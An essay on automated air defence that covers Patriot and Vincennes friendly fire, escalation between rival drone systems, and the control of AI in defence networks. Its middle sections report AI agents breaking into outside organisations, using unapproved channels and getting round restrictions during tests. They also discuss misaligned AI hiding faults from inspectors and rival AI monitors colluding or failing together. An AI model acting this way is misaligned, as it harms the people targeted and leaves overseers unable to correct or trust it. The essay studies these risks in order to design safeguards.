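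If 600 drones reach a city within ten minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the city needs ten officers. Against 6,000 drones it needs 100, and in ten seconds an officer can do little more than accept the computer's recommendation. Ballistic missiles leave even less time. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that intercepting them is too fast and too complex for a person to control each step. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, began working on the Patriot air-defence system in the late 1970s.

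Patriot crews can approve each shot, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American nuclear missile defence system that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have been used at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where almost everything on its radar would have been hostile, whereas Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly.

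During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But Patriot also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

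After the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that someone would check before it could fire. Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own sensor, searching for the missile, detected the F/A-18 instead.

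Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, an automatic network over a country with 3,000 flights a day would shoot down an aircraft about once a week. The rate should be much lower in peacetime, when airliners broadcast their positions, but the network would have to run every day for decades.

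The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot friendly fire on identification equipment that performed very poorly, weak data links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic procedure that the Army had trained operators to trust. The Army also said in a briefing that 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The board wanted operators to have more control, but it also said that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design. Drexler's defences would have to stop such attacks.

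Taking the decision away from the machine also created a risk. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He also doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then understand a complicated situation within seconds.

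Human operators also shoot down the wrong aircraft. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner's altitude as it climbed, but sailors told the captain that it was descending. He had less than five minutes to decide, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

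Admiral William Crowe, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the captain and put most of the blame on Iran. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Crowe suggested that the ship's large display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This simple automation might have exposed the mistake, though he doubted that altitude alone had been decisive.

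Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters returning to their carrier, hitting one and missing the other by one or two aircraft lengths. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's data link had been down for three hours that evening and its identification system had been faulty for weeks, but the crew believed both were working. Investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es by mistake, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suggests that a fighter pilot was responsible.

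Human judgement did prevent a disaster in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Stanislav Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and he dismissed the warning before ground radar could confirm or refute it. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was new. By contrast, the Gettysburg's crew thought their equipment was working, and the Army had taught Patriot operators to trust theirs.

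An interceptor fired by mistake does far less harm than a nuclear missile fired by mistake, so a world that relied on interceptors could tolerate more false alarms than one that relied on quick retaliation. It would probably also have more of them, because interceptors have to respond to small drones as well as missiles.

### Two automated defences facing each other

A defence that looks like an attack can draw fire. The Register (2004) reported that an American F-16 pilot in Iraq in 2003 fired a missile at a Patriot battery after being warned that a radar had targeted him, which he assumed was Iraqi. When software runs the defences on both sides, each side's reaction can also trigger a reaction from the other.

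In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used software to price a book about flies. One program always set its price slightly below the other's, and the other always set its price about 27 per cent higher. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price above $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Suppose two countries each have 4,000 interceptor drones and software that keeps 20 per cent more in the air than it can see across the border. A false alarm makes country A launch 100. B responds with 120, A goes to 144, and so on. If each response takes 30 seconds, one side will have more than 3,800 in the air after ten minutes, although nobody has attacked. The drones can fly for only about ten minutes, so each side then has to land them and leave its airspace undefended, or use them while it can.

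If each side instead kept 10 per cent fewer in the air than it could see on the other side, the numbers would fall to about 12 in the same time. Neither government can find this problem by testing its own software, because it arises only when the two systems interact. Inspection by a rival would help. The two sides could agree on limits to automatic responses, or run both programs against each other in a simulator. After an accident, they could compare sealed records to show that it was not deliberate. But inspection could reveal the response rules, which are among the facts that an attacker would most like to know. A state might also stage an "accident" to test how its rival reacts.

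### Why misalignment matters more in a defence network

An error usually ends when somebody corrects it, but a misaligned AI system might resist correction or hide that it needs any. Testing cannot easily rule this out, because a system can behave well whenever inspectors are watching.

The small network that steers an interceptor poses the least risk, because it recognises drones and can do little else. Drexler's plan also needs much more capable AI to design defences, allocate interceptors, repair software and run factories. These systems would have access to sensors and weapons across the country, and some would be authorised in advance to act without asking. Officials would hesitate to switch them off on weak evidence of a problem, because that would leave the country undefended. If rivals used the same components, a fault might appear on both sides at once.

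AI agents acted outside their authority several times in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In METR's view, their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

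AISI, the British institute, also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack, because they count only completed attacks.

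The developers mostly responded by stopping work while they improved their controls. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it suspended most work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies promised to embed independent evaluators.

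None of these agents controlled weapons. A company can suspend a model for two weeks, but a country that found a fault in its air defences during a crisis would have to either rely on them or do without them.

### Whether rival systems can check each other

*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) argues that rival AI systems can be reliable together even if some of them are not. To make collusion harder, Drexler would give them different training and let them communicate only through a few narrow channels. They could then deceive people only if all of them told compatible lies without being able to plan them together, and a single critic could expose the rest. Drexler first developed this argument for systems that answer questions. He also lists the conditions that make collusion easier, and an air-defence network tends to meet several of them.

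| What makes collusion easier | What Drexler would do instead | What an air-defence network tends to need |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Involve many systems | A few command programs that direct thousands of weapons |
| The plan works even if some refuse | Let any one critic spoil it | Batteries that can fight on when others fail |
| The systems are alike | Use different training and opposing goals | One cheap model copied into every interceptor |
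| They communicate freely | Allow only a few channels | Sensors and launchers that share data at once |
| They deal with each other repeatedly | Give each system single tasks and no memory | Software that learns from one raid to the next |

Drexler's safeguards therefore suit development better than combat, because rival critics have time to examine a new design or software update before anyone installs it. During flight, a simple controller that keeps each drone inside its own country's borders offers more protection than another critic's review.

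The Hugging Face attack shows how Drexler's conditions can fail. The agents were supposed to be isolated but were not. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, but it still went ahead. Drexler could fairly answer that his design would give some agents the job of exposing the others.

Systems can also fail together without colluding. Suppose each of three monitors misses one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same action about one time in a million. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss the same action about one time in 200, or 5,000 times as often. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

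The AI researcher known as davidad hopes for nearly the opposite of Drexler's arrangement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He expects well-aligned AI systems to use formal proofs to show each other that they are trustworthy, and to form a coalition against rogue ones. He thinks good systems will resemble each other, while each rogue system will go wrong in its own way. If he is mistaken and the systems in the coalition share a flaw, the proofs will help only if they cover it.

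A rival's inspectors come closer to the critic Drexler wants than anything a government could set up at home, because their employer benefits from finding faults. Their AI tools may be less independent than they look, since Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models. Inspection also connects two networks that Drexler would keep apart, though restricting the connection to a pass or fail result would limit what could travel between them. An agreement could let both sides stand down their defences together while one repaired a fault, so that neither had to choose between a suspect defence and none.

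### Capture by intruders, suppliers and insiders

Intruders who broke into the system that sends out software updates could reprogram every interceptor as quickly as the owner could. They could also get in through a supplier. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from the American software company SolarWinds. The US government identified the hackers as Russian intelligence. Up to 18,000 customers, including several federal agencies, had installed the update.

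Insiders may be the hardest to stop, because they already have authority. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Automated forces may not refuse such an order. The paper warns about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems given secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable AI.

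Making a force unable to invade does little to prevent a coup. Launchers 100 kilometres from the border cannot threaten a neighbour, but those around the capital can reach parliament, the television stations and the airport. A controller that stops drones from crossing the border still lets them attack anywhere inside the country. Removing the drones' explosive charges would protect citizens as well as neighbours, though drones built to ram aircraft could still injure people or keep opponents' planes on the ground.

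Most safeguards against capture slow the defence down somewhere, though seldom at the moment of firing.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Divided keys | Officials from several bodies must approve any change in what the weapons may attack | Nothing for ordinary shots, perhaps hours for a new rule |
| Audited command rules | Software rejects orders outside an agreed list and records all orders | Almost nothing per order, but days to extend the list for an unforeseen attack |
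| Diverse suppliers | A battery fires only if two of three companies' programs agree | A fraction of a second per shot, and days for each update |
| Regional commands | Nobody controls more than one region's batteries | Minutes or hours to move interceptors between regions |

Using different suppliers also reduces errors. If each program mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy once in 1,000 encounters, two of the three will make that mistake together about three times in a million, provided that their mistakes are independent. If they share a weakness, it could happen as often as once in 1,000. But using different suppliers can slow the response to a new drone. If the companies need 2, 6 and 15 days to teach their programs to recognise it, the battery cannot reliably fire at it until the sixth day, when the second program is ready.

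Davidson and his co-authors also want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, but it conflicts with the safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to ensure that people can always overrule the software. During an invasion, an enemy could also try to trick a battery's software into treating its orders as illegal. A narrow ban is easier to test than a general duty to judge whether orders are legal. For example, interceptors could refuse to attack anything on the ground, whoever gave the order.

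Alignment does not protect against capture, because a perfectly obedient system obeys whoever controls it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take over, since the plotters would have to rely on their AI systems with few people left to control them.

Foreign inspectors could notice some kinds of capture. If somebody rewrote the command rules or replaced two suppliers' programs with a third, the hashes would change. A neighbour has reason to care, because a new regime might abandon the agreement. But the inspectors' connection gives hostile intelligence services a possible way in. A link that can physically only send data out would close that route, though inspectors could then no longer send the random number that stops an owner from replaying an old report. Inspectors would also check only what the agreement covers,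 and a general who turned interceptors on his own parliament might not be breaking it.
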